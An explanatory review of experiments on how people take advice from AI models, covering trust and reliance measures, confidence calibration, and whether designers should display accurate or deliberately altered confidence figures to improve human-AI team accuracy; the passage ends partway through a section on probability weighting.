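# Whether changing a model's outputs makes people trust it more and improves human-AI team performance

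## How people take advice from a model, and how trust and joint performance are measured

In many jobs, people now make decisions with advice from a model. A doctor reads a scan alongside a predicted diagnosis, and a loan officer reads an application alongside an estimate of whether the borrower will repay. The model may be a small program trained on past records or a chatbot, but the person makes the final decision. Researchers in psychology, machine learning and human-computer interaction study how people use this advice and whether changing what the model shows can improve their decisions.

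Take the loan officer. An application arrives from a borrower with a middling credit score, and the screen shows an 80% chance of repayment. A designer could change almost everything about that output:

- the number, by displaying 90% or 70% where the model's own estimate is 80%
- the wording, by writing "likely to repay" in place of a percentage
- the explanation, by listing the facts that raised or lowered the estimate, or the smallest change to the application that would reverse it
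- the amount shown, by hiding the estimate until the officer asks for it
- the recommendation itself, by advising refusal where the estimate points to approval, or by giving no advice at all

Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers received AI recommendations. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate the recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

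A bank might change its model's output because it wants officers to trust the model more, follow it more often, or make fewer bad loans. A change can achieve one of these goals without the others, so experimenters need a way to measure each.

### The two-stage experiment

Most of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor system, an experimental design that psychologists developed to study advice between people. Here, the participant is the judge and the model is the advisor. In a typical trial, from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of someone, predicts one of two outcomes, and rates their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the model's prediction with a short explanation, make a final prediction, and rate their confidence again. The difference between the two answers shows how far the advice moved the participant, though it also includes any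 change they would have made without the advice.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), Nizri, Azaria and colleagues asked 175 online workers to act as loan officers and gave each of them 20 applications. For each application, the worker rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise the rating. The worker then learned whether the real borrower had repaid, and rated the model's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. Workers earned ten cents for each firm approval or refusal that the outcome proved right and lost ten cents for each one it proved wrong. Different groups saw different versions of the estimates, so the experimenters could attribute differences in behaviour to the estimates.

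Other studies vary the stages. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), advice appeared only when it differed from the participant's first answer. In a trial run with ten students, none had changed an answer that the model agreed with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaced the line of advice with a conversation of up to five minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and only they came to rely more on an accurate chatbot than on an inaccurate one.

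In the one-stage version, participants see the advice from the start. This is probably closer to how many people use a model at work. But the experimenter never learns what participants would have answered alone, and so can't distinguish those who followed the model from those who already agreed with it.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) follows the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Experimenters usually measure trust by asking people for a single rating, as in the loan experiment, or by giving them a questionnaire. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, cites a 12-item trust scale that researchers have validated for current AI applications and a three-item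 short form.

Reliance is what a person does with the advice, and it is only loosely connected to trust. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variance in behaviour. A designer who raises trust ratings therefore still knows little about how people will act on the advice.

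As a made-up example of how reliance and accuracy are measured, suppose a loan officer decides 100 applications in two stages.

| Officer's first answer | Model's advice | Officer's final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 45 |
| wrong | right | right | 18 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 7 |
| right | wrong | right | 6 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 15 |

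Unaided accuracy is how often the officer is right without the model, which is 45 + 6 + 9 cases, or 60%. The model is right in 45 + 18 + 7 cases, or 70%. Joint accuracy is how often the final decision is right, which is 45 + 18 + 6 cases, or 69%. The advice raised the officer's accuracy by 9 percentage points, but the bank would have done slightly better by letting the model decide alone.

Complementary performance means that the person and the model together beat both the person alone and the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) made this the test of a human-AI team, and the officer narrowly fails it. If the officer had kept two more of the right answers abandoned on the model's advice, joint accuracy would have been 71%. It could not exceed 85% here, because the officer and the model give the same wrong answer in the last 15 cases. Tasks with more than two possible answers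 have no such ceiling. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can then settle on an answer that neither member proposed, or average two numerical estimates.

Reliance shows clearly only in the 40 disagreement cases, where the officer's first answer differs from the model's. The officer switched to the model's answer in 27 of them (18 + 9), a switch fraction of 68%. Many studies also give the agreement fraction, the share of all final answers that match the model's. Here it is 87%, which overstates the officer's reliance because in 60 of those 87 cases the officer had the same answer before seeing the advice.

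Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures that separate these in cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the model's answer when their own was wrong and the advice is right. Someone who switches in 18 of 25 such cases scores 72%. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong. Someone who keeps it in 6 of 15 such cases scores 40%. A person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both measures, while someone who always follows the model scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

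When the advice is a number, experimenters often measure how much a person follows it using the weight of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) defines this as how far the person moves from their first estimate toward the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between the two. If a loan officer first puts the chance of repayment at 60%, sees the model's estimate of 80% and settles on 70%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

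A loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) shows why one measure is not enough. (XAI, or explainable AI, refers to methods that show why a model gave its output.) Participants judged ten loan applications with help from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction, while another could also question a GPT-4 chatbot about the reasons for it. The switch fraction was 31% without explanations and 57% with the chatbot, so the chatbot succeeded if judged by reliance alone. But relative self-reliance was 57% without the chatbot and 11% with it, meaning that participants with the chatbot who had been right at first nearly always gave way to wrong advice. Joint accuracy was 62% in one group and 63% in the other, and it averaged 64.5% across all versions of the experiment, below the model's own 70%.

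### Calibrated confidence

Much of the debate about what to show people concerns the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own prediction. If the loan model puts the chance of repayment at 80%, it predicts repayment with 80% confidence. If it puts the chance at 30%, it predicts default with 70% confidence. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, treat calibrated confidence as the model's likelihood of being right on a given case. They add that the person's own likelihood of being right matters just as much for deciding whose judgment to follow.

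The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, sets out the steps. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\right|$$

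Here *M* is the number of bins, *n* is the number of predictions, and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of predictions in bin *m*; acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. The error is zero when accuracy equals average confidence in every bin.

Suppose the loan model makes 50 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then makes another 50 at 50% confidence and gets 30 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first bin, ten points below its confidence, and 60% in the second, ten points above. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. A designer can remove this error without changing any predictions by displaying 80% where the model produced 90%, and 60% where it produced 50%.

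Nizri and colleagues recalibrated their real loan model with isotonic regression, a method that maps the model's raw scores onto observed frequencies without reversing their order. The calibration error, which is the typical gap between the displayed probability and the observed rate, fell from 6.4 percentage points to 0.6, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

A low calibration error does not make a confidence figure useful. The invented model above is right in 70 of its 100 predictions. If it displayed 70% for every application, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the officer could not tell which predictions were more likely to be right. The display of 80% and 60% is also perfectly calibrated, and it gives the officer that information. Pavlovic makes the same point with pictures of animals. If seven out of ten pictures are cats, a model that answers "cat" every time at 70% confidence has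 a calibration error of zero.

Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a model's confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model can have it without being calibrated. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the extreme example of a model whose confidence is 100% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one. A reader who knew this pattern could spot every mistake, but one who took the 99% at face value would be badly misled. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), designers can often fix calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

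The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. If all 100 invented predictions go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 70%, and the error falls from 0.10 to zero because the overstatement and understatement cancel. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that when a model is nearly always right, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low error. So when an experiment finds that calibrated confidence did or did not help people, it also matters how much the confidence varied from case to case, and whether it varied with the model's mistakes.

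### Different measures under the same name

Experimenters define and score "appropriate reliance" differently, though it roughly means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure it and found three scoring methods. Ten studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer, so a wrong answer after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first. Ten use Schemmer's approach, which excludes cases where the person and the model began with the same answer. The other two take the "dominance" view, which scores all possible outcomes by whether the technology's influence did good or harm.

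An officer may start with the wrong answer, receive correct advice and switch to it. This counts as appropriate reliance on the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

The measures differ in their results as well as their names, even when applied to the same behaviour. In the invented table, the officer's final answer was wrong in 24 of the 30 cases with wrong advice, so over-reliance on the traditional view is 80%. Excluding the 15 cases in which the officer was already wrong makes it 9 of 15, or 60%. The review's own appendix uses another formula, which divides those nine cases by all the disagreement cases and gives 23%.

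Some studies report a single percentage that combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance, so the explanations had not measurably helped them tell right advice from wrong.

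Researchers also measure trust in different ways, through people's ratings and through their behavior, and whether a change increases trust can depend on the measure. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants answered questions about their trust in an AI system and played a game with it. Each could send the AI up to 100 points, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the AI chose how much to return. The study used the amount sent as a measure of trust. Nizri and colleagues treated a closer match between people's decisions and the model's estimates as a sign of trust. In their experiment, changing the displayed probabilities affected that match, but trust ratings hardly differed between versions, except that participants rated a model with random outcomes lowest.

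Joint accuracy has a more settled meaning, and 16 of the 22 studies in the review report it. It still has to be compared with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. The invented officer's joint accuracy of 69% is well above the 60% the officer manages alone, but slightly below the 70% the model manages alone.

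## The view that models should show their accurate confidence unchanged

The simplest view of what to display is that designers should make the model's confidence as accurate as they can and then show it to everyone unchanged. Designers can still rescale the model's raw scores, as Nizri and colleagues did with their loan model, but they should not move the displayed confidence away from the rate at which the model is right.

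Accurate confidence matters in the hypothetical loan example from earlier, where the model is right in 80% of one half of its cases and 60% of the other half. Suppose an officer working alone is right 65% of the time in both halves. The officer takes the model's displayed confidence at face value, follows the model when that confidence is above 65%, and otherwise relies on their own judgment.

| Displayed confidence in the two halves | What the officer does | Joint accuracy |
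|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% (calibrated) | follows the model in the first half only | 72.5% |
| 90% and 70% (overstated) | follows the model in both halves | 70% |
| 60% and 50% (understated) | ignores the model in both halves | 65% |

The officer can tell which answers to doubt, and do better than the model's 70%, only with the calibrated display.

The same display also suits other people. The 80% and 60% figures are enough to show a colleague who is right 85% of the time to ignore this model throughout, and a trainee who is right half the time to always follow it. If a designer adjusted the figures to suit one of them, the other could go wrong. One accurate estimate can also serve users with different stakes. A bank that earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default should lend when the chance of repayment is above 80%, while a bank that loses $9,000 instead should lend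 only when it is above 90%.

The last argument is that showing accurate confidence is more honest. If the displayed figure matches the model's record, the designer has nothing to hide from the person reading it. A designer who is free to change the figure could do so for good or bad reasons. For example, a software vendor paid for each approved loan would have an incentive to raise it.

Calibration has to be maintained. A model calibrated on last year's loan applicants may be overconfident after a recession, and a loan officer who has learned to rely on its numbers will be slow to notice.

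### Early experiments

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in the 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker judged 40 people, drawn equally from five levels of model confidence. The model was well calibrated. Half the workers saw a message giving its confidence as a frequency, such as being right 8 times out of 10 on similar individuals.

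Workers who did not see the model's confidence switched to its answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw it switched much more often when it was above 80%, and seemed to switch less when it was below 60%. The pattern held even for workers who had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction.

But joint accuracy did not improve. The workers were right 65% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the model, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. They were like an officer who is right 55% of the time in the second half of the loan cases, where the model is right 60% of the time. Such an officer can see that the model is unsure but is still less likely to be right. When the model was confident, the workers' initial answers seldom differed from its own, so their greater willingness to switch changed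 few decisions.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model by removing marital status from its data and telling those workers about the removal. This lowered the model's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%, which left the workers little to add. Zhang and colleagues suggested that showing confidence would improve decisions more when the person and the model make different mistakes. A modest gain could also have gone undetected because each version of the experiment had only nine workers.

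In a small follow-up, nine more workers saw a chart of how each fact had raised or lowered the prediction, and they switched about as often when the model was confident as when it wasn't. Papantonis and Belle (2023) reviewed this and similar experiments in *Why not both?* and concluded that confidence had done at least as well as explanations for joint accuracy and was easier to communicate. In their own experiment with 112 people, explanations improved understanding of the model, while confidence was enough for performance.

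Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found a weaker effect on behaviour. They asked 1,224 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Some people saw a model whose confidence was always between 50% and 80%, and others saw one that made the same predictions with confidence between 80% and 100%. Among those whose model was right in only 55% of the first 20 cases, higher confidence raised estimates of its accuracy by about 7 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on trust ratings and no reliable effect on how often people switched.

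Telling people about the model's overall accuracy had a larger effect. When the experimenters said it had been right 90% of the time on earlier data, instead of 60%, people switched about 5.5 percentage points more often and rated their trust higher. Once people had seen the model's record in the first 20 cases, that record had an even larger effect. This complicates the case for showing confidence, since people may give more weight to a summary of past performance than to a figure about the decision in front of them. However, each person in this experiment saw either high confidence figures throughout or fairly low ones throughout. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a generally confident model than of whether they can use confidence to pick out its doubtful answers.

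### What overstated and understated confidence do

In 2024, researchers published two experiments that changed only the confidence displayed by a simulated model. Each had 126 participants, who decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the model was right 70% of the time.

Three groups of 42 participants saw a model whose displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its confidence on a single photograph could be up to 15 points above or below that average. Participants first judged ten practice photographs and answered questions about their trust in the model. They then judged 30 more, answering once before seeing the model's advice and once after. In the first experiment, they never learned which answers were right.

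The calibrated display raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the overstated display and 6.5 for the understated one. Overstated confidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and understated confidence led them to reject more correct advice. These two kinds of error statistically accounted for the whole difference in accuracy. People alone were 65% accurate, so joint accuracy was about 77% with calibrated confidence and 72% with either of the others. Even with the miscalibrated displays, people probably did slightly better than the model, but they lost much of the benefit of calibrated confidence.

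Only about a quarter of the participants with a miscalibrated model noticed the miscalibration. Trust in the model's predictions averaged between 5.0 and 5.2 out of 7 in all three groups, so a designer who checked only the trust ratings would have missed the harm.

The second experiment tested whether a warning would help. Before the practice photographs, the researchers told participants whether their model was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave an example of what that meant. Participants also learned whether each practice answer was right and how accurate the model had been overall. About three quarters now recognised the miscalibration, but their decisions were no better.

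| Average displayed confidence | Accuracy gain without warning or feedback | Accuracy gain with both |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (understated) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overstated) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

No difference in these gains between the two experiments was statistically significant. People with a miscalibrated model came to trust its predictions less, as well as its confidence, although it was right just as often as the calibrated one. In principle, someone who knew that the model overstated its confidence could have subtracted ten points and kept trusting its predictions. When the display overstated the model's confidence, people accepted wrong advice less often than in the first experiment, but they also rejected correct advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers suggested that people judge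 a model as they would a colleague, taking too much confidence for arrogance and too little for a lack of skill.

This is good evidence for correcting confidence figures before users see them, because a warning leaves each user to make the correction alone. The evidence about calibration is narrower, because the researchers matched the model's average confidence to its overall accuracy but did not require that answers given at 60% confidence be right 60% of the time. The experiments therefore show what happens when confidence is too high or too low overall, but not how much people gain when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

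### Separating right answers from wrong ones

That second property is metacognitive sensitivity, and the loan example shows why it may matter more. If the model displayed a calibrated 70% for every application, the officer would follow it every time and be right 70% of the time. If it displayed its original, miscalibrated 90% and 50%, the officer would follow it only in the first half and be right 72.5% of the time overall. Sensitivity limits how much a display can help, and calibration determines whether a person who takes the numbers at face value gets that help.

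*Beyond Accuracy* turns this into a formula. It measures sensitivity by the area under the curve, or AUC: the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and an AUC of 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly. An ideal decision-maker has a switch-point, the level of confidence at which the model is exactly as likely to be right as they are. They follow the model above it and keep their own answer below it. If the person is right with probability *c* and the model with probability *θ*, joint accuracy is

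$$P = c\,\big[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\big] + \theta\,\big[1-\Phi(r)\big]$$

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{logit}(c)-\mathrm{logit}(\theta)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, logit(*p*) is the log-odds ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and *d* is the distance between the model's typical confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on the log-odds scale. A share Φ(*r*) of the model's right answers and a share Φ(*r* + *d*) of its wrong answers fall below the switch-point. The first term therefore covers the cases the person decides, and the second covers the right answers the person accepts from the model. As *d* grows, more of the model's mistakes fall below the switch-point, where the person has a chance to correct them.

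The experimenters tested the idea with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw the model's answer and confidence and could change their answer. Each person did 100 trials with one of five simulated models. The predictions in the table come from putting the participants' average unaided accuracy, 55%, into the formula.

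| Model's accuracy | AUC | Predicted joint accuracy | Observed joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

With the model's accuracy fixed at 66%, confidence that better separated its right answers from its wrong ones raised joint accuracy by 11 points. The model in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, yet people did better with it than with three models that were 66% accurate. People came close to what the formula predicts for an ideal decision-maker, falling two to four points short in the three middle rows.

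They had favourable conditions, however. They saw the correct answer after every trial, so they had 100 chances to learn what high and low confidence meant for their model, and an AUC of 0.99 is close to perfect. Under the formula, the model's sensitivity also makes no difference if the person is hardly ever right alone, because they should then always follow the model. In a similar case, Zhang and colleagues' workers did not give better answers than the model at any level of confidence.

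*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reported a large effect that also concerns sensitivity, though the paper calls it calibration. In the experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with a simulated AI system that was right half the time and described its confidence as high, medium or low. The researchers called an answer calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when its answer was calibrated and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

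Calibration is usually a property of a whole set of answers, and even a perfectly calibrated model is sometimes wrong at 90% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues showed that people follow confident advice and discount hesitant advice, so they do well on a puzzle when the advice is confident and right or hesitant and wrong, and badly when the confidence is misleading. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the misleading cases used different puzzles from the others, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order.

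### A model that reports where it tends to err

A confidence figure doesn't tell people why an answer is doubtful. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried to give people more information by training a second model on the first one's mistakes. The first model predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year and was right 80% of the time. The second, a decision tree, used a series of simple questions about age, education and so on to sort people into groups for which the first model did well or badly.

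The experimenters decided that showing the tree would overwhelm people, so one group instead saw the model's overall accuracy beside its accuracy for similar individuals, for example 80% and 82.5%. Three other groups saw the prediction with an ordinary confidence score, with the model's overall accuracy, or on its own. A fifth group worked without the model. Each of the 272 participants judged 40 people.

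| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and their averages were slightly above the model's 80%. People shown the plain confidence score did at least as well as those shown the more elaborate report.

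The experiment also shows that confidence that looks accurate can make people more likely to follow a model's mistakes. The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the experimenters had chosen these so that its displayed confidence was low in four and high in four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw confidence had about 40% lower odds of following the model when it was wrong with low confidence, but nearly three times the odds when it was wrong with high confidence. The report on similar people seemed to reduce the second effect, to about 1.9 times the odds of the prediction-only group, but the difference between the report and confidence groups was not statistically significant. A larger experiment would be needed to tell whether knowing where a model errs protects people from its confident mistakes. The second model also correctly identified whether the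 first was right only 66% of the time.

### Whether people can read the numbers

All of this assumes that people know how to use a figure such as 75%, and many may not. Fregosi and colleagues point out that earlier experimenters disagreed about whether 75% counts as high or medium confidence. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research in which laypeople struggled to use numerical information and followed wrong advice despite signs that it was unreliable. If people react too weakly to 80%, an accurate 80% will mislead them, and the officer in the loan example will not make the comparison that the argument depends on.

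A defender of accurate confidence can answer that designers should change the format of the confidence but not its meaning. Zhang and colleagues used "8 times out of 10" because earlier work suggested that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Behzad and colleagues expressed the figure as a track record on similar people, and Fregosi and colleagues used words. But words are less precise, since "highly confident" can cover both 80% and 95%, and a bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment needs to know which one applies.

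People can also learn what a confidence figure means if its meaning stays the same. Participants in *Beyond Accuracy* could do this because they saw the correct answer after every trial. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and so has far fewer chances to learn. In such jobs, the case for showing confidence unchanged depends more on format and training. Its defenders must also explain experiments in which people made better decisions after designers deliberately altered the displayed confidence.

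## The view that displayed confidence should be altered to suit how people read it

Some researchers argue that designers should judge a confidence figure by what readers come to believe when they see it. If people treat 80% as though it were lower, an accurate 80% misleads them, and a higher figure could give them a more accurate belief.

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who gives too little weight to high chances of repayment. When shown an accurate 80%, the manager decides as if the chance were 67%. In odds, 80% is 4 to 1, and the manager responds to the square root of that, 2 to 1. A designer who knew this could display 16 to 1, or 94%, and the manager would decide as if the chance were 80%.

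This kind of error can cost money. The bank in the earlier example should lend when the chance of repayment is above 80%. Xu and Dean's manager would treat a 90% chance as 75% and refuse a loan that would earn the bank $500 on average.

People may also read the displayed confidence correctly but give too much weight to their own first answer. Exaggerating that confidence can push them toward a better answer, but only by making them more certain of it than they should be. The main experiments on altered confidence have not separated this problem from misreading, although the two problems require different alterations.

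### Fitting the display to people's responses

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, recorded how people responded to advice, fitted a model of that behaviour, and used it to search for the best way to display confidence. They did not assume that people misread confidence in any particular way.

They began with 246 US participants and four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a Reddit comment, and a person's income level from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale from one answer to the other, with the midpoint meaning they were unsure. They then saw the advice as a mark on the same scale and could move the pointer again, which they did about half the time.

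The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants who had worked without advice. The experimenters told participants the advice was about 80% accurate but never told them whether any particular answer was right.

The behaviour model has two stages, each a small neural network. The first predicts whether a person will move the pointer, and the second predicts how far they will move it if they do. Both use the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and facts about the person such as age, education and opinion of AI. On new data, the second network explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved the pointer.

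The first network predicted that people were most likely to change their answers when the advice was confident and wrong. Most first answers were right, so confident wrong advice usually contradicted them. Exaggerating confidence is therefore risky, because it strengthens bad advice as well as good.

The researchers then chose a formula for altering the displayed confidence:

$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mathrm{sign}(A)\,(\alpha |A| + \beta)}}$$

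Here *A* is the log-odds of the original advice, positive for one answer and negative for the other, and *g*(*A*) is the displayed probability. The formula raises the odds in favour of the recommended answer to the power α and then multiplies them by *e*<sup>β</sup>. The recommended answer never changes, and the confidence stays the same when α = 1 and β = 0.

For example, when α = 1 and β = 1, the adjustment multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72. Confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, which become 4.1 to 1, so the display shows about 80%. The correction for Xu and Dean's loan manager corresponds to α = 2 and β = 0.

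| Original confidence | Display with α = 1, β = 1 | Display with α = 2, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 74% | 52% |
| 60% | 80% | 69% |
| 70% | 86% | 84% |
| 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

The two settings have similar effects on confident advice but very different effects on doubtful advice. Advice with close to 50% confidence looks fairly certain when β = 1, but still looks like about 50% when α = 2 and β = 0.

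To choose α and β, Vodrahalli and colleagues ran the recorded cases through the behaviour model and minimised the predicted error of the final answers:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta} \sum_i \big[(1-a_i)\,L(r_i, y_i) + a_i\,L(\hat{r}_i, y_i)\big]$$

For each case *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted chance that the person changes their answer, *r<sub>i</sub>* is their first answer, *r̂<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted answer if they change it, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the truth. The penalty *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the answer gave to the truth, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Both *a<sub>i</sub>* and *r̂<sub>i</sub>* depend on the displayed confidence, and therefore on α and β. The best fit had a large β, which the researchers took to mean that advice helps people little unless its confidence reaches a certain level.

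The researchers tested the fitted display on 50 new US participants for each task, randomly assigning each person to the original or the altered advice. Accuracy and confidence in the right answer rose more with the altered advice on nearly all the tasks. They then tested the same display, still fitted to US data, on 50 UK participants for each of the two picture tasks. Final accuracy was higher with the altered advice by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings, 1.7 points on the cities, and 5.2 points overall. The accuracy gain was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries.

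The gain in confidence is weaker evidence that people ended up with accurate beliefs. The researchers scored confidence from 0 at the midpoint of the scale to 1 at the end, and counted it as negative when the answer was wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence would score 0.36 on average. If they always claimed to be certain, they would average 0.6, even though their stated beliefs would be less accurate.

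### Why exaggeration helped

The advice was much better than people's own judgments. The last column below comes from the first round of data, in which nobody saw altered confidence.

| Task | People alone | Advice | People after unaltered advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

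On every task, a person who always copied the advice would have beaten the average participant. Almost anything that made people follow it more often should therefore have improved their performance, whether or not it improved their understanding of probability. If the experimenters gave the same 80% figure on all four tasks, they also understated how accurate the advice was on the two picture tasks.

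A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how much joint accuracy can depend on how often people accept contrary advice. Suppose a person is right 64% of the time, the advice is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, accepting half of all contrary advice gives a joint accuracy of 77%, and accepting 70% of it raises that to 82%. If the person is instead right 90% of the time and the advice 64%, the same change lowers joint accuracy from 77% to 72%.

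This probably explains much of the conflict with the city-photograph experiments described earlier, in which overstated confidence reduced the benefit of a model that was only about five points more accurate than its users. Vodrahalli and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since the altered display helped more on the two tasks with the most accurate advice. They acknowledge that they did not test experts or tasks on which people usually outperform the advice.

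A smaller experiment with the paintings casts doubt on the idea that people were reading the probabilities better. Each of two groups saw a confidence level that stayed the same for every answer, so people couldn't use it to tell which answers were doubtful. The mark was halfway between the midpoint and the end of the scale for one group, and almost at the end for the other.

| Display | People | Accuracy before and after advice | Adjusted gain |
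|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence | 25 | 69.0%, 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Fitted alteration | 28 | 69.9%, 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Constant, moderate confidence | 23 | 63.2%, 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Constant, high confidence | 24 | 70.3%, 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted gain allows for differences in people's first answers. On that measure, constant high confidence did as well as the fitted display, and both did better than the original confidence. The groups are too small to rank the three altered displays. But if people can gain as much from a display that doesn't show which cases are doubtful, they probably benefited mainly because they followed the advice more often.

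Some of the "exaggeration" on the paintings may only have made underconfident advice more accurate, which could explain part of the gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the original advice as roughly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074, but they calculated that figure across all four tasks together. Confidence that was too low on the paintings and too high on the income questions could partly cancel out in the combined figure.

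The researchers concluded that designers should overstate a model's confidence in some cases but not all. In a simplified version of their model of how people use advice, people adopt the advice outright if its confidence exceeds their own by more than ten points, and otherwise ignore it. Someone who is 70% sure, and right to be, would ignore a model that is 75% sure. Displaying 81% would lead them to adopt the more reliable answer, but would also make them six points too sure of it. When the model's confidence is close to 50%, the harm from this overconfidence outweighs the benefit, so the best display leaves the figure unchanged. For people who are underconfident in their own answers, the best display understates the model's confidence so that they don't defer too readily.

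### Correcting for probability weighting

Nizri and colleagues started from a theory of how people treat probabilities. In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. A common form of this weighting function is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

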